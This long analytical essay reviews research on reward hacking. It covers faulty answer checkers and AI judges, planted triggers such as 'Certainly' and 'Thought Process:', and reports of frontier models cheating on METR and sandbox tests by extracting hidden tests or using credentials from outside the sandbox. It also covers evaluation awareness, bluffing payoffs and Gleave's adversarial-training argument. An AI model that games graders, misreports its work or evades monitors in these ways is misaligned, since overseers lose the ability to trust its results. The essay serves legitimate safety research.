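No one seems to have repeated the human study with its faults corrected. The nearest later evidence is *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which compared a model before and after RLHF on different tasks from the original study. After training, evaluators gave more than 80% of its answers the highest rating, an increase of 48% over the baseline. On a benchmark called Marketplace, four kinds of misleading language also became more frequent: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. These figures don't show whether people made more mistakes about what was true, which is the part of the original finding that most needs a second test.

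### When misleading pays better than being right

The net reward gap favors correct answers when the policy can find them and the reward can distinguish them from incorrect ones. The reading experiments changed both conditions together. The original policy had too little of the text to find the answer, and its reward was computed without any of the text. The corrected run supplied the full text to both.

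The question-answering experiment doesn't test the case most relevant to stronger models, in which the policy has all the information it needs and the evaluator doesn't. Testing that case on this task would take one more training run, with the policy given the full passage and the reward model given none of it, followed by a human study. Accuracy might still rise, because true answers are often easier to argue for, or it might stall if inventing evidence is easier than finding it. The programming experiment comes closest to this case, because the policy received complete information for about two thirds of the problems while the reward covered only easy inputs. In that experiment, the share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18 percentage points.

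Neither team varied what the evaluators could check, so the results can't directly separate targeted pressure from diffuse pressure. Wen and colleagues list the lack of evaluators with different abilities as one limitation of their study.

A model can also become more accurate while its errors become more convincing. Suppose people accepted 70% of the corrected model's wrong answers, as they did in the original experiment. With 28% of its answers wrong, people would accept a wrong answer on about 20% of all questions. The figure for the original model before RLHF is about 23%, because just under half its answers were wrong and people accepted about 47% of those. A developer would see higher accuracy and fewer people misled overall, but the remaining errors would be much harder to catch. They would occur on questions where the policy couldn't find the answer or the reward model couldn't recognize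 it.

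## Pressure against automated tests and AI judges

For their programming task, Wen and colleagues used an automatic check as the reward and deliberately made it weak to imitate the way people test code. Developers now use automatic checks and AI judges for much of post-training and try to make them accurate. These graders still make mistakes, and a policy can often exploit those mistakes more easily than it could exploit a person's.

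In the earlier citation example, catching two fabrications in ten removed the incentive to fabricate because the penalty was heavy. But a program that can't detect a fault misses it every time, and when it does catch a trick, it usually gives a score of 0, the same as for any failed attempt. So on a problem that the policy can't solve, a trick that works one time in ten still earns a higher average score than an honest attempt.

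Programs also score far more answers than people could. They scored about 5.3 million during DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run, so a trick that appeared in one answer out of 100,000 would have come up about 50 times. A program also lacks the variety of a pool of human raters, who notice different faults. Adding more AI judges restores less of that variety than their number suggests, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of automated graders, cites an estimate that nine leading AI judges amount to about two independent votes.

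Automation also helps developers, because they can reproduce a fault in a grading program exactly, repair it and rescore every earlier answer, which is impossible with human graders.

### How the graders work

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model with automatic checks, typically using GRPO. The checker gives each answer in a group a 1 or a 0. If every answer in the group scores the same, the model learns nothing from that question. For mathematics, the checker extracts the final answer and converts it to a standard form before comparing it with an answer key.

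Researchers have extended this approach to medicine, science and open-ended writing, where an AI judge scores answers against a rubric. For a question about chest pain, the rubric might give points for advising urgent care and for asking about other symptoms. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something important, which a more accurate judge wouldn't fix.

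Current training pipelines combine automated tests with AI judges. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on automatic checks alone, but added an AI judge with rubrics for V3.2. In V4, the model being trained also judges its own outputs on tasks that are hard to verify.

### Where they go wrong

According to the studies that Gupta and Joshi review, different graders tend to err in different directions.

| Grader | Usual mistake | Example |
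|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | Rejects right answers | 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were right |
| Software tests | Accept wrong programs | A known-incorrect fix passed on 28.5% of sampled tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified |
| AI judge | Accepts wrong answers | Single symbols and stock opening phrases fooled Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time on average, and OpenAI's o1 6.0% |

The pattern has exceptions. When language models wrote new tests to repair weak coding tasks, 61.9% of those tests rejected the correct solution. One answer checker accepts any number that is off by one when the right answer is 10,000 or more. A policy gains little from this fault because it must first get within one of the right answer. Gupta and Joshi conclude that an error's harm depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it.

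### Errors a policy can exploit

Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts, and ρ⁻ the share of right answers that it rejects. If these errors are otherwise random, a right answer earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The reward gap between them is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

A checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones has a J of 0.7. Training against it is slower than training against a perfect checker, but still favors right answers. At J = 0, training favors neither right nor wrong answers, and below 0 it favors wrong ones.

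Policies can improve even when many of their rewards are randomly wrong. As Gupta and Joshi summarize, Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which lowers J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards on only 30% of questions.

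Qwen's results should be treated with some caution because, in another experiment, a related Qwen model gained 21.4 points on the same benchmark from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Researchers disagree about why, and one explanation is that the model had already seen the problems. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

The formula for J fails when the errors depend on something the policy can control. Suppose a judge makes only one kind of mistake, accepting any answer that begins with a certain phrase, and 1% of the policy's answers begin that way. J is about 0.99, so the judge looks nearly perfect. But using the phrase raises the expected reward from 0.1 to 1 on a problem that the policy otherwise solves 10% of the time, and from 0.9 to 1 on a problem it otherwise solves 90% of the time. The pressure toward the phrase is therefore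 strongest on the problems that the policy solves least often.

Egashira and colleagues (2026) planted faults in a checker for arithmetic tasks. With a correct checker, the policy's accuracy reached 85.6%. Accuracy fell to 0.6% when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and stalled at 64.3% when it accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly". The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because that trigger brought too little extra reward.

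The damage tracked the trigger's initial frequency multiplied by its advantage, which is how much better answers with the trigger scored than the average answer. If p is the frequency, the advantage is (1 − p) times the reward gap between answers with and without the trigger, so the product is p(1 − p) · gap. This covariance also governs weak optimization under a KL penalty. The result suggests that a trick becomes dangerous when it both raises the reward and already appears in the policy's answers.

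Policies also find faults that nobody planted. In one experiment, an AI judge tended to accept answers that opened as if they were about to reason, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. A developer would notice either failure by reading a few samples. The failure was less obvious on inductive logic puzzles, where the checker tested only whether the model gave each example the right label. Some models learned to list the labels instead of finding the rule behind them, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles.

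### Errors that act as noise

A grader can have a measurable blind spot that ordinary training does not exploit. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python problems, accept 15.3% of a base model's programs that more extensive tests reject, although only about half of those programs are wrong. In *When the Reward Suite is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained policies against such tests. The gaps in the tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20, and the false positives did not increase over 800 steps. The wrong programs that passed probably had too little in common for the policy to learn to produce more of them.

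Wrong rejections have a different effect. When Egashira and colleagues made their checker reject answers in English, the policy switched to Chinese. The switch recovered credit that the checker had been withholding from right answers, without earning any for wrong ones. It still shows that training can change a conspicuous habit to suit a faulty grader, and someone who had asked in English would probably not want an answer in Chinese.

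The errors of AI judges are harder to classify. Gupta and Joshi cite *VerifyBench* (2026), in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than it had started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If an 81%-accurate judge erred at random, and equally often on right and wrong answers, J would be 0.62 and the policy should still have improved. The decline therefore suggests that the weaker judges' errors followed patterns, although other details of the training could have contributed.

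A checker's accuracy is a rough guide to how well it works as a reward. One trained checker was far more accurate than a common rule-based one, but using it as the reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points.

### Graders that share the policy's mistakes

Some of the evidence that RLVR tolerates errors came from Shao and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an answer key made up of the model's own wrong answers and found that it still improved a great deal. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked that key using GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker and an AI judge, and checked a sample of the judge's decisions by hand. They removed 16.4% of the entries, mostly because the supposedly wrong answers were correct.

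Zhu and Kang then trained the model on the 12,769 problems that remained. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained with a correct key, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in the required format. With half the key wrong, none of the five modified training algorithms they tried recovered the lost points.

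Human errors did similar harm. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries, and found mistakes in 372 of them. Across five base models, training on the original examples gave 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. So whether an imperfect checker is good enough, as Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye argue in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), depends heavily on the kind of error.

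Gupta and Joshi class these wrong keys among the errors that a policy can't exploit, presumably because no single trick works across questions. That seems too lenient a classification for the key built from the model's own answers. The model earned 149% more reward on average with this key than with a correct one, partly because the key contained answers the model already tended to give. But training still rewarded the model for its own mistakes, one question at a time, and made it more confident in them.

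An AI judge may accept the policy's mistakes if it shares the misconceptions behind them, and the risk is greatest when the policy judges itself. Some researchers have used the policy's most common answer to each question as the answer key. In one such run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the training reward kept rising. In one study, adding correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented this kind of collapse, provided that the researchers chose those problems carefully instead of at random.

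### Judges get worse as policies change

Developers usually measure a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers, but a policy's answers change as it trains. Gupta and Joshi cite a test, done outside training, in which a judge without an answer key rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. Better models' mistakes may be harder to spot, so a judge can become less reliable as the policy improves, even if the policy has learned nothing specific to that judge.

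*Reward Hacking in Rubric-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar decline during training. Under a weak judge of medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65%. Under a strong judge, the share showed no such trend. Even so, other judges comparing the answers without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4% of prompts, so the rubric itself must have left out much of what made answers good.

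A policy does not find every weakness. In an experiment with eight biases planted in rubric judges, training exploited six, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. Biases less closely tied to the task took longer to find.

Attempts to repair faulty judges and checkers have had mixed results. Retraining a judge on the meaningless strings that had fooled it prevented all eight collapses in one set of runs, but another search found new strings that fooled the repaired judges 9% to 31% of the time. Egashira and colleagues tried replacing their faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. When they used the perfect checker every tenth step, training that would have stalled was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required using it every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

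### Test-gaming by frontier models

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, encountered cheating when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task prohibited. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

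| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, though it notes that the wording of the instructions can affect the rate. In July 2026, agents in another OpenAI evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents' most common reason for joining in was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it (Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

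Anthropic publishes rates of similar behavior in its system cards. *Reward Hacking*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model gamed coding problems with no legitimate solution 37.5% of the time, and 20.0% when the prompt discouraged such tricks. The rates for the older Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively. For newer models, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) relays results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine the model. Most of the tasks were impossible without breaking out. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

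Independent groups have compared models from several developers. The security company Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments. It counts tampering with the scorer, undermining the task's purpose and crossing a boundary, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists more of Gray Swan's results. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, uses CheatBench to measure shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key, as described in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives early results from another benchmark still in development.

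All of these tests included Claude Opus 5.5, and its rate varies about ninefold between them.

| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weakened sandbox | 3.3% | Mythos 5.2 3.1%, Mythos 5 39% |
| Gray Swan | 4.1% | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
| CheatBench | 11% | Muse Spark 1.3 39%, Grok 78% |
| peralice's benchmark | About 30% | Fable 5.2 about 10% |

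No single figure therefore gives a model's general rate of gaming. The tests consistently show large differences between models, which is evidence against the idea that training on automatic checks inevitably produces heavy gaming. But the tests covered only finished models, and without each model's rate before reinforcement learning, they can't show how much of the gaming was added by that training.

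A low rate may also mean that a model has recognized the test. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, said they suspected they were being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's reviewers linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic did not say in which direction, or by how much, this awareness changed the model's behavior.

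In a small experiment that peralice calls very tentative, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when an added sentence said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.1's rate barely moved, from 57% to 53%. From Fable 5.1 to 5.2, the odds of cheating fell by a factor of about 15 with the sentence and about 2.6 without it. Cheating became rarer in both conditions, so this isn't evidence that training increased it when models seemed to be unobserved. But whatever changed between the versions reduced cheating much more when the model was told that its behavior was being measured. The sentence might also have simply reminded the model to follow the rules.

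METR is somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior was easy to see and that OpenAI doesn't train against the model's written reasoning. METR says it might worry more if later models showed much less misbehavior, because they could have learned to evade detection. When a developer penalizes the cheating it detects, the reward gap becomes negative for obvious tricks but stays the same for the rest, so the pressure becomes targeted.

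### What carries over to human evaluators

The distinction between exploitable errors and noise also applies to human raters, whose blind spots resemble exploitable errors and whose random slips resemble noise. People and programs can share a blind spot. In Wen and colleagues' study, the human evaluators and the two-test reward both relied on easy inputs. Like AI judges, people probably get worse at judging as models get stronger, since a better model's mistakes should be harder for anyone to spot.

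Training on human ratings is less likely to collapse as quickly or as completely. No rater would approve an empty answer, and a policy can't read a rater's verdict in advance or overwrite it, as some models did with their tests. Human judgments also usually reach the policy through a reward model. That model scores consistently and can score millions of answers, but its scores reflect the raters' average reaction, so a trick that fools half of them earns only part of the reward it would earn from a program that misses it every time.

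Training against automatic checks could still change how a model treats people. Wang and colleagues argue that a model that learns shortcuts on some tasks can learn a general strategy of treating the evaluator as separate from the task. The late o3 checkpoint that did whatever it believed the grader wanted fits this account. However, no experiment described here trained a model only on automatic checks and then measured how often it misled people.

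An automated grader can catch cheating that a person skimming the same answers misses. In peralice's post, a grader had marked some of Fable 5.2's answers as cheating, and peralice, after skimming them, suspected the grader was wrong. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code, and that the difference materially changed what its solutions did.

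## Is it right to treat training as an adversary of the evaluator?

Psychologists studied people who supervise machines, such as pilots flying with an autopilot, long before language models existed. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a standard review, describes how people monitor a usually reliable system less closely and sometimes follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. In a typical experiment, participants watch an automated system while doing other tasks, and the researchers decide in advance when the system will fail, so the failures don't depend on what a particular participant tends to overlook.

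Training a model on its evaluators' scores can break this independence. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers, and its evaluators miss 30 of them. If training removes 56 of the 70 errors they catch and none of the others, 44 errors remain, and the share that evaluators miss rises from 30% to 68%. The model is more accurate than before and evaluators still miss only 30 errors, but the model's errors now depend on the evaluators' weaknesses. The adversarial view is the stronger claim that training adds to those 30 missed errors.

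Gleave (2023), in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, defends a version of this view. He wrote the post for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, and argues that the relationship between a model and whatever scores it is inherently adversarial, because training optimizes the model for a high score. The adversary need not be clever or have any intentions, and could be just the training algorithm. The argument has five premises:

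1. Evaluators share blind spots.
2. The blind spots survive into the reward.
3. The policy produces outputs that exploit them often enough for training to reinforce those outputs.
4. The exploiting outputs earn more than honest work.
5. Correction comes too late.

All five have to hold for the same blind spot. An evaluator may have many blind spots for which one of them fails.

### Shared blind spots

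The forum dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* quotes and discusses a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors".

One objection is that developers often use human ratings for questions that have no right answer, where preferring one response to another doesn't mean the rater has missed a fact. The RLHF Book's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* gives as examples which poem is better, which explanation is clearer and which tone is kinder.

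But many answers mix taste with claims of fact. An explanation may seem clearer because it leaves out an important exception, and a rater who doesn't know the subject will prefer it for that reason. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, an imaginary conversation between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir, led to a long discussion of such cases in the comments. One commenter, writing as Doomimir, suggested that raters would reward falsehoods that nearly everyone believes and detailed citations that nobody has time to check. They would also approve of advice whose harms appear only years later, as with leaded gasoline, because they score an answer as soon as they have read it.

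These examples were hypothetical, but Search Arena's users did favor answers with more citations even when the citations were irrelevant. The first premise probably holds for some kinds of answer in any large pool of raters. It is much less clear what share of a model's training those answers make up.

### From ratings to reward

In the original dialogue, Simplicia doubts that biased ratings would reduce performance much. She points out that neural networks can learn to recognize handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than the most common wrong one.

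In the comments, one reader replied that the correct label was still the most common in these experiments, even when the researchers concentrated the errors on a single confusing alternative. When that alternative became as common as the correct label, accuracy fell from almost 90% to about 50%. If most raters prefer the wrong answer to some kind of question, the network should learn that answer, by the same reasoning. Another reader thought the experiment counted against Yudkowsky, because a bias affecting a large minority of labels is also predictable, yet it had done little harm.

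They also disagreed about an OpenAI experiment in which a strong model learned from a weaker model's labels. Using rough values from the charts, the first reader estimated that the weak model was right 60% of the time, and that the strong model agreed with about 90% of its correct labels and 70% of its wrong ones. The strong model would be wrong on 6% of questions through its own mistakes and on 28% because it copied the weak model's. It would be more accurate than the weak model (66% against 60%), but more than four fifths of its errors would be copied. The second reader pointed out that stronger models copied fewer of the weak model's mistakes.

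A stronger reward model could therefore correct some rater errors while still getting most of its own errors from the raters. The discussion links this to AI researcher Paul Christiano's 2015 distinction between learning what label a person would give a video and learning to recognize what the video shows. A system that predicts the person's label could label a video as an apple because the video offers the viewer $100 to do so. Developers want a reward model that recognizes what the video shows, but whenever the two differ, the labels they train it on reward predicting the person's label.

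Neither experiment trained a policy against a reward model, so they are evidence only about this premise. They suggest that a blind spot persists when most raters share it and the reward model can recognize the cases where it applies, and that errors made by a minority of raters mostly average out.

### Finding the trick

Training can reinforce a trick only if the policy produces it. In a comment written in her voice, the character Simplicia notes that GPT-4 could think of bribing or threatening its raters but did not do so. She credits the KL penalty and the fact that language models get most of their abilities from pre-training. By contrast, the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object learned its behavior from scratch through reinforcement learning.

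Commenters challenged both parts of this explanation in their replies. The KL penalty discourages text that is improbable under the reference model, whether or not it is harmful, and web pages contain plenty of threats and promises. Bribes may be rare because they don't work on raters, who know that the model can't pay. The commenter writing as Doomimir recalled an exercise in which people had to persuade a partner to open a closed fist. Threats and empty promises failed, and only two people succeeded, one by paying a dollar and the other by tricking the partner into thinking the exercise was over.

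The tricks most likely to work on raters are less exotic, such as a confident tone or an invented citation. The reference model already produces these, so the third premise doesn't require unusual behavior for them. The premise is more doubtful for tricks with several parts. If a deception requires three independent moves, and each appears in 5% of answers, all three appear together in one in 8,000 answers. If each move also earns some reward by itself, training could raise each to 50%, and the complete deception would then appear in one in eight answers. If only the complete deception is rewarded, training can't reinforce it until the policy produces all three moves together by chance.

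### When honest work pays less

Gleave raised the best evidence against the fourth premise in the comments on his post. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, produced much less toxic text than the original GPT-3 and followed instructions better, and GPT-4 was better still. If fooling raters usually earned more reward than helping them, RLHF would not have made the models more useful. The corrected version of Wen and colleagues' reading experiment also supports Gleave's objection, because accuracy rose once the policy and the reward model could read the passage.

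But honest work can pay more on average and less on difficult problems. Suppose a solved problem earns 1 point and an honest admission of failure earns 0. A bluff, meaning an answer that only looks like a solution, earns 1 if the evaluator misses it and loses c points if the evaluator catches it. If evaluators catch a share k of bluffs, the average reward for bluffing is

(1 − k) − c · k

Bluffing pays on any problem that the policy would solve less often than this. The table gives the success rate below which bluffing pays.

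| Share of bluffs caught | No penalty | Penalty of 1 point | Penalty of 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 90% | 75% |
| 10% | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 20% | 80% | 60% | Never pays |
| 40% | 60% | 20% | Never pays |

Giving credit for admitting failure further narrows the range of problems on which bluffing scores higher on average than honesty. If 10% of bluffs are caught and the penalty is 4 points, bluffing scores higher on problems that the policy solves less than half the time. Awarding 0.3 points for an honest admission, instead of none, lowers that threshold to about 29%. Training with the same evaluator can therefore encourage honesty on easy problems and deception on hard ones.

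Gleave and other researchers built a much purer adversary by training a program specifically to defeat KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any human. Their program used less than 14% of KataGo's training compute but won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. Gleave takes this as evidence that greater capability doesn't by itself make a system hard to exploit.

The Go program had little chance of winning by ordinary good play, so finding a weakness was almost the only way it could earn reward. A language model can usually earn reward by answering well, so training is a much weaker adversary of its evaluators on most tasks, though not on those where the model rarely finds a good answer. Exploitation can also do the developer little harm. Gleave gives the example of a self-driving car that circles the block because stickers on road signs confuse its reward model. As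 long as crashing still carries a heavy penalty, the result is only a delay.

### Whether correction comes in time

One commenter on Gleave's post argued that a reward model need not resist every possible attack, because developers can collect new ratings as the policy changes. The reward model only has to reflect people's preferences among the current policy's answers. When the policy exploits a flaw in the reward model, the resulting answers appear in the next batch that people rate, and those ratings correct the reward model. A fragile reward model therefore requires more labels, but the commenter wrote that RLHF "degrades pretty gracefully". The commenter believed that developers were already getting more from each label as models grew, and expected commercial incentives to continue the trend.

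Gleave accepted much of this for ordinary RLHF. At worst, he thought, the policy would move from one flaw to the next, which would be "useless, but probably not that dangerous". But he expected the number of labels to matter a great deal, and suggested that it could grow exponentially instead of linearly. Suppose a reward model has 20 quirks. If each correction removes one quirk wherever it appears, 20 corrections are enough. If each correction removes only one exact combination of quirks, there are about a million combinations to correct.

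Later research at FAR.AI gives each side some support. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) found that larger language models were hardly more resistant to attack than smaller ones when fine-tuned only on ordinary data, but clearly more resistant when both were trained on attacks. Training a reward model on fresh ratings of the policy's own answers is somewhat like training it on attacks, so larger reward models might make better use of those ratings. However, the attacks in the study were much simpler than an argument that misleads a rater. One kind added a few tokens to a spam email so that a classifier would no longer recognize it as spam.

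Gleave also thought that labels would become a bottleneck once models had to learn abilities beyond the human examples in their training data. RLHF at the time mostly brought out what a model could already do, which took relatively few steps. Teaching it something new would take many more, and people couldn't rate enough answers quickly enough to keep the reward model accurate. The commenter doubted that models would need so much new teaching. To predict the writing of many people well, a model may have to be smarter than they are, and a small amount of RLHF might then be enough to bring out superhuman abilities.

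Since then, developers have run much longer reinforcement learning, as Gleave's argument implied they would need to. But developers such as DeepSeek mostly used automatic checks rather than collecting human labels at the same rate. This avoids Gleave's bottleneck only where such checks exist, so the bottleneck remains for open-ended answers.

The commenter also suggested that DPO, then new, should remove the problem because it has no separate reward model. Gleave suspected that reward hacking would still happen inside the policy. Rafailov and colleagues' later results with DPO and similar methods support his suspicion.

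The commenter acknowledged from the beginning that RLHF still requires *people* to not be fooled by the policy's answers, and called this "a pretty different problem". Gleave agreed that fresh labels stop helping when answers are too complex for people to judge. So the exchange is mainly about errors that the reward model adds to people's judgments, and neither side claims that more ratings from the same people would correct a blind spot they share.

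Developers may not know there is anything to correct. In the *Shoggoths* discussion, Simplicia cited an early study of summarization in which the reward model's score kept rising as the KL penalty weakened, while human preference for the summaries rose at first and then fell. She found this encouraging because researchers could measure the problem and stop in time. The commenter writing as Doomimir answered that the study used human ratings as its standard, so it could not have detected cases where the ratings themselves were wrong. An experiment can show such errors only if its evaluator is better than the one used in training.

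Even a temporary mistake could have lasting effects. Gleave worried mainly that once training has rewarded an undesirable behavior, later corrections might teach the model to hide it instead of removing it. The commenter thought that exploiting a reward model would usually make a system less productive and do little other harm, so companies would fix it early. The study of simulated users by Williams, Carroll and colleagues partly fits Gleave's worry, because filtering out false claims about bookings led the model to find a subtler way to please users.

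Gleave suggested a more careful procedure. A developer trains the policy for a while, collects ratings of its answers and updates the reward model, then returns the policy to its earlier checkpoint and repeats the training with the corrected reward. The policy would keep little or nothing that it had learned from the faulty reward. He expected this to require many more labels, and the number of extra labels would measure how serious the weakness was. The procedure would still depend on raters recognizing bad answers.

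### Do larger models exploit raters more?

A commenter writing in character as Doomimir under *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* said they had heard from people who worked with RLHF that larger models exploit raters' mistakes more and are harder to get to do what developers want. This is hearsay, and the commenter gave no model, measurement or named source. They added that, because they were writing in character, they would not necessarily defend everything Doomimir said.

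The reply in Simplicia's voice asked for details, while acknowledging that confidentiality agreements might prevent people from giving them. It mentioned a rumor from a DeepMind employee that the larger Gemini models were difficult to train, and guessed that the cause was ordinary overoptimization, as in an older model that filled its summaries with repeated question marks and the phrase "pls halp". Neither the rumor nor the guess is any better as evidence. The reply also cited Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size made little difference to overoptimization. That finding comes from an experiment, but the experiment didn't involve human judgment.

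NVIDIA's later observation that more capable policies exploit reward models more is at least first-hand, but NVIDIA gave no figures, and the observation doesn't concern people's judgment. No one has published the experiment that would settle the commenters' dispute. Researchers would train policies of several sizes against the same human-derived reward and measure how often people accept their wrong answers. The policies would need to start with similar rates of convincing errors, or the researchers would have to compare how much the odds of such errors changed at each size.

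### Why the argument may fit later systems better

Filan (2024) introduces the interview in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* by saying that people have long noted that RLHF runs into difficulties when models are smarter than their raters. Greater intelligence alone doesn't make all five premises true, but several changes in training could make each of them more plausible.

Longer reinforcement learning gives the policy more chances to produce a rare trick, and more time to assemble a complicated one from parts that are rewarded separately. In 2023 Gleave thought developers avoided running reinforcement learning for roughly 10% as many steps as pre-training because it would lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek has since reported that V3.2's post-training budget exceeded 10% of its pre-training cost. Steps and cost aren't directly comparable, but training seems to be moving into the range he was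 worried about. How much this matters for human evaluators depends on how many of the additional steps use rewards based on human judgment.

Evaluators will also have to judge more work that they can't check. Automatic tests are taking over the grading of tasks with clear answers, so human judgment may increasingly matter for long research reports, strategic advice and large software projects. A commenter in the *Shoggoths* discussion imagined an AI programmer so capable that people couldn't find all the vulnerabilities in its code. The commenter thought training would then favor code with vulnerabilities that only a superhuman reviewer could notice.

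This goes too far, because training favors a vulnerability that reviewers can't see only if it correlates with something they reward. That could easily happen, since secure code often takes longer to write and may be harder to read. But the fourth premise still needs evidence of such a correlation, and the fact that reviewers can't see the vulnerability isn't evidence of one.

A model that can infer how it is graded doesn't have to find exploits by chance. *Sam Marks's Shortform* notes that models sometimes write things like "let's hack" in their reasoning before they exploit a reward, and also reason openly about whether someone is evaluating them. Such a model could try an exploit that was very rare among the reference model's answers, and use it only where it expected the grader to miss it. Højmark and colleagues found part of this ability in a late o3 checkpoint, but did not test whether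 it used exploits selectively in this way.

The remaining change is that honest improvement may bring smaller gains. A better model solves more problems, so bluffing should score higher than an honest attempt on fewer of them. But a developer who wants to use computing power well will drop problems that the model always solves, since the model learns nothing from them under GRPO, and add harder ones. Training then stays concentrated on problems that the model sometimes fails, where bluffing can score higher. If evaluators also catch fewer bluffs on the harder problems, bluffing scores higher over a wider range of success rates. With a penalty of 1 point, if the share of bluffs caught falls from 40% to 20%, the success rate below which bluffing scores higher rises from 20% to 60%.

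### Developments that work against the argument

Better-informed evaluators would weaken the first premise and could reverse the fourth. When the penalty is heavy, even a modest rise in the share of bluffs caught can remove the incentive to bluff. Giving raters the source documents, more time or a record of what an AI agent did may therefore have a large effect.

Evaluators may be able to learn from a model's written reasoning, which Marks thinks is open because concealing information there doesn't earn a higher reward. He asks whether developers could train another output channel reserved for honest statements and never subject to pressure toward dishonesty. Evaluators could then learn about tricks that the answer conceals. The proposal depends on keeping ordinary rewards away from the channel, because penalizing every admission of cheating would teach the model to stop admitting it.

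AI assistants could also check citations, run code or point out weak steps in an argument. Gleave thought this could protect people from being tricked, but not from an answer that fools both the person and the assistant. Different AI judges make similar mistakes, which suggests that this risk is greater when the assistant resembles the model it is checking. As a possible solution, Gleave proposed that the assistant answer "I don't know" when it meets something unfamiliar, instead of giving a wrong judgment, and that further checking resolve those cases. He considered this difficult, but plausibly easier than building an assistant that is never fooled.

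Developers can keep some evaluators out of the reward. Training doesn't directly reward a model for fooling a tool that only tests the finished model, although Gleave warns that it can do so indirectly if developers use the tool's results to stop a run or change the settings. For human ratings, a developer could give a small group of experts plenty of time, never train on their judgments, and compare them with the ordinary ratings at several checkpoints. If the ordinary raters approved wrong answers more often as training progressed but the experts did not, the developer would have evidence of exploitation early enough to act on it.

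Honest work may also start to earn more reward, as it did in the corrected reading experiment. But training would become less adversarial as models improve only if developers added harder problems no faster than they improved their evaluators' ability to judge the answers.
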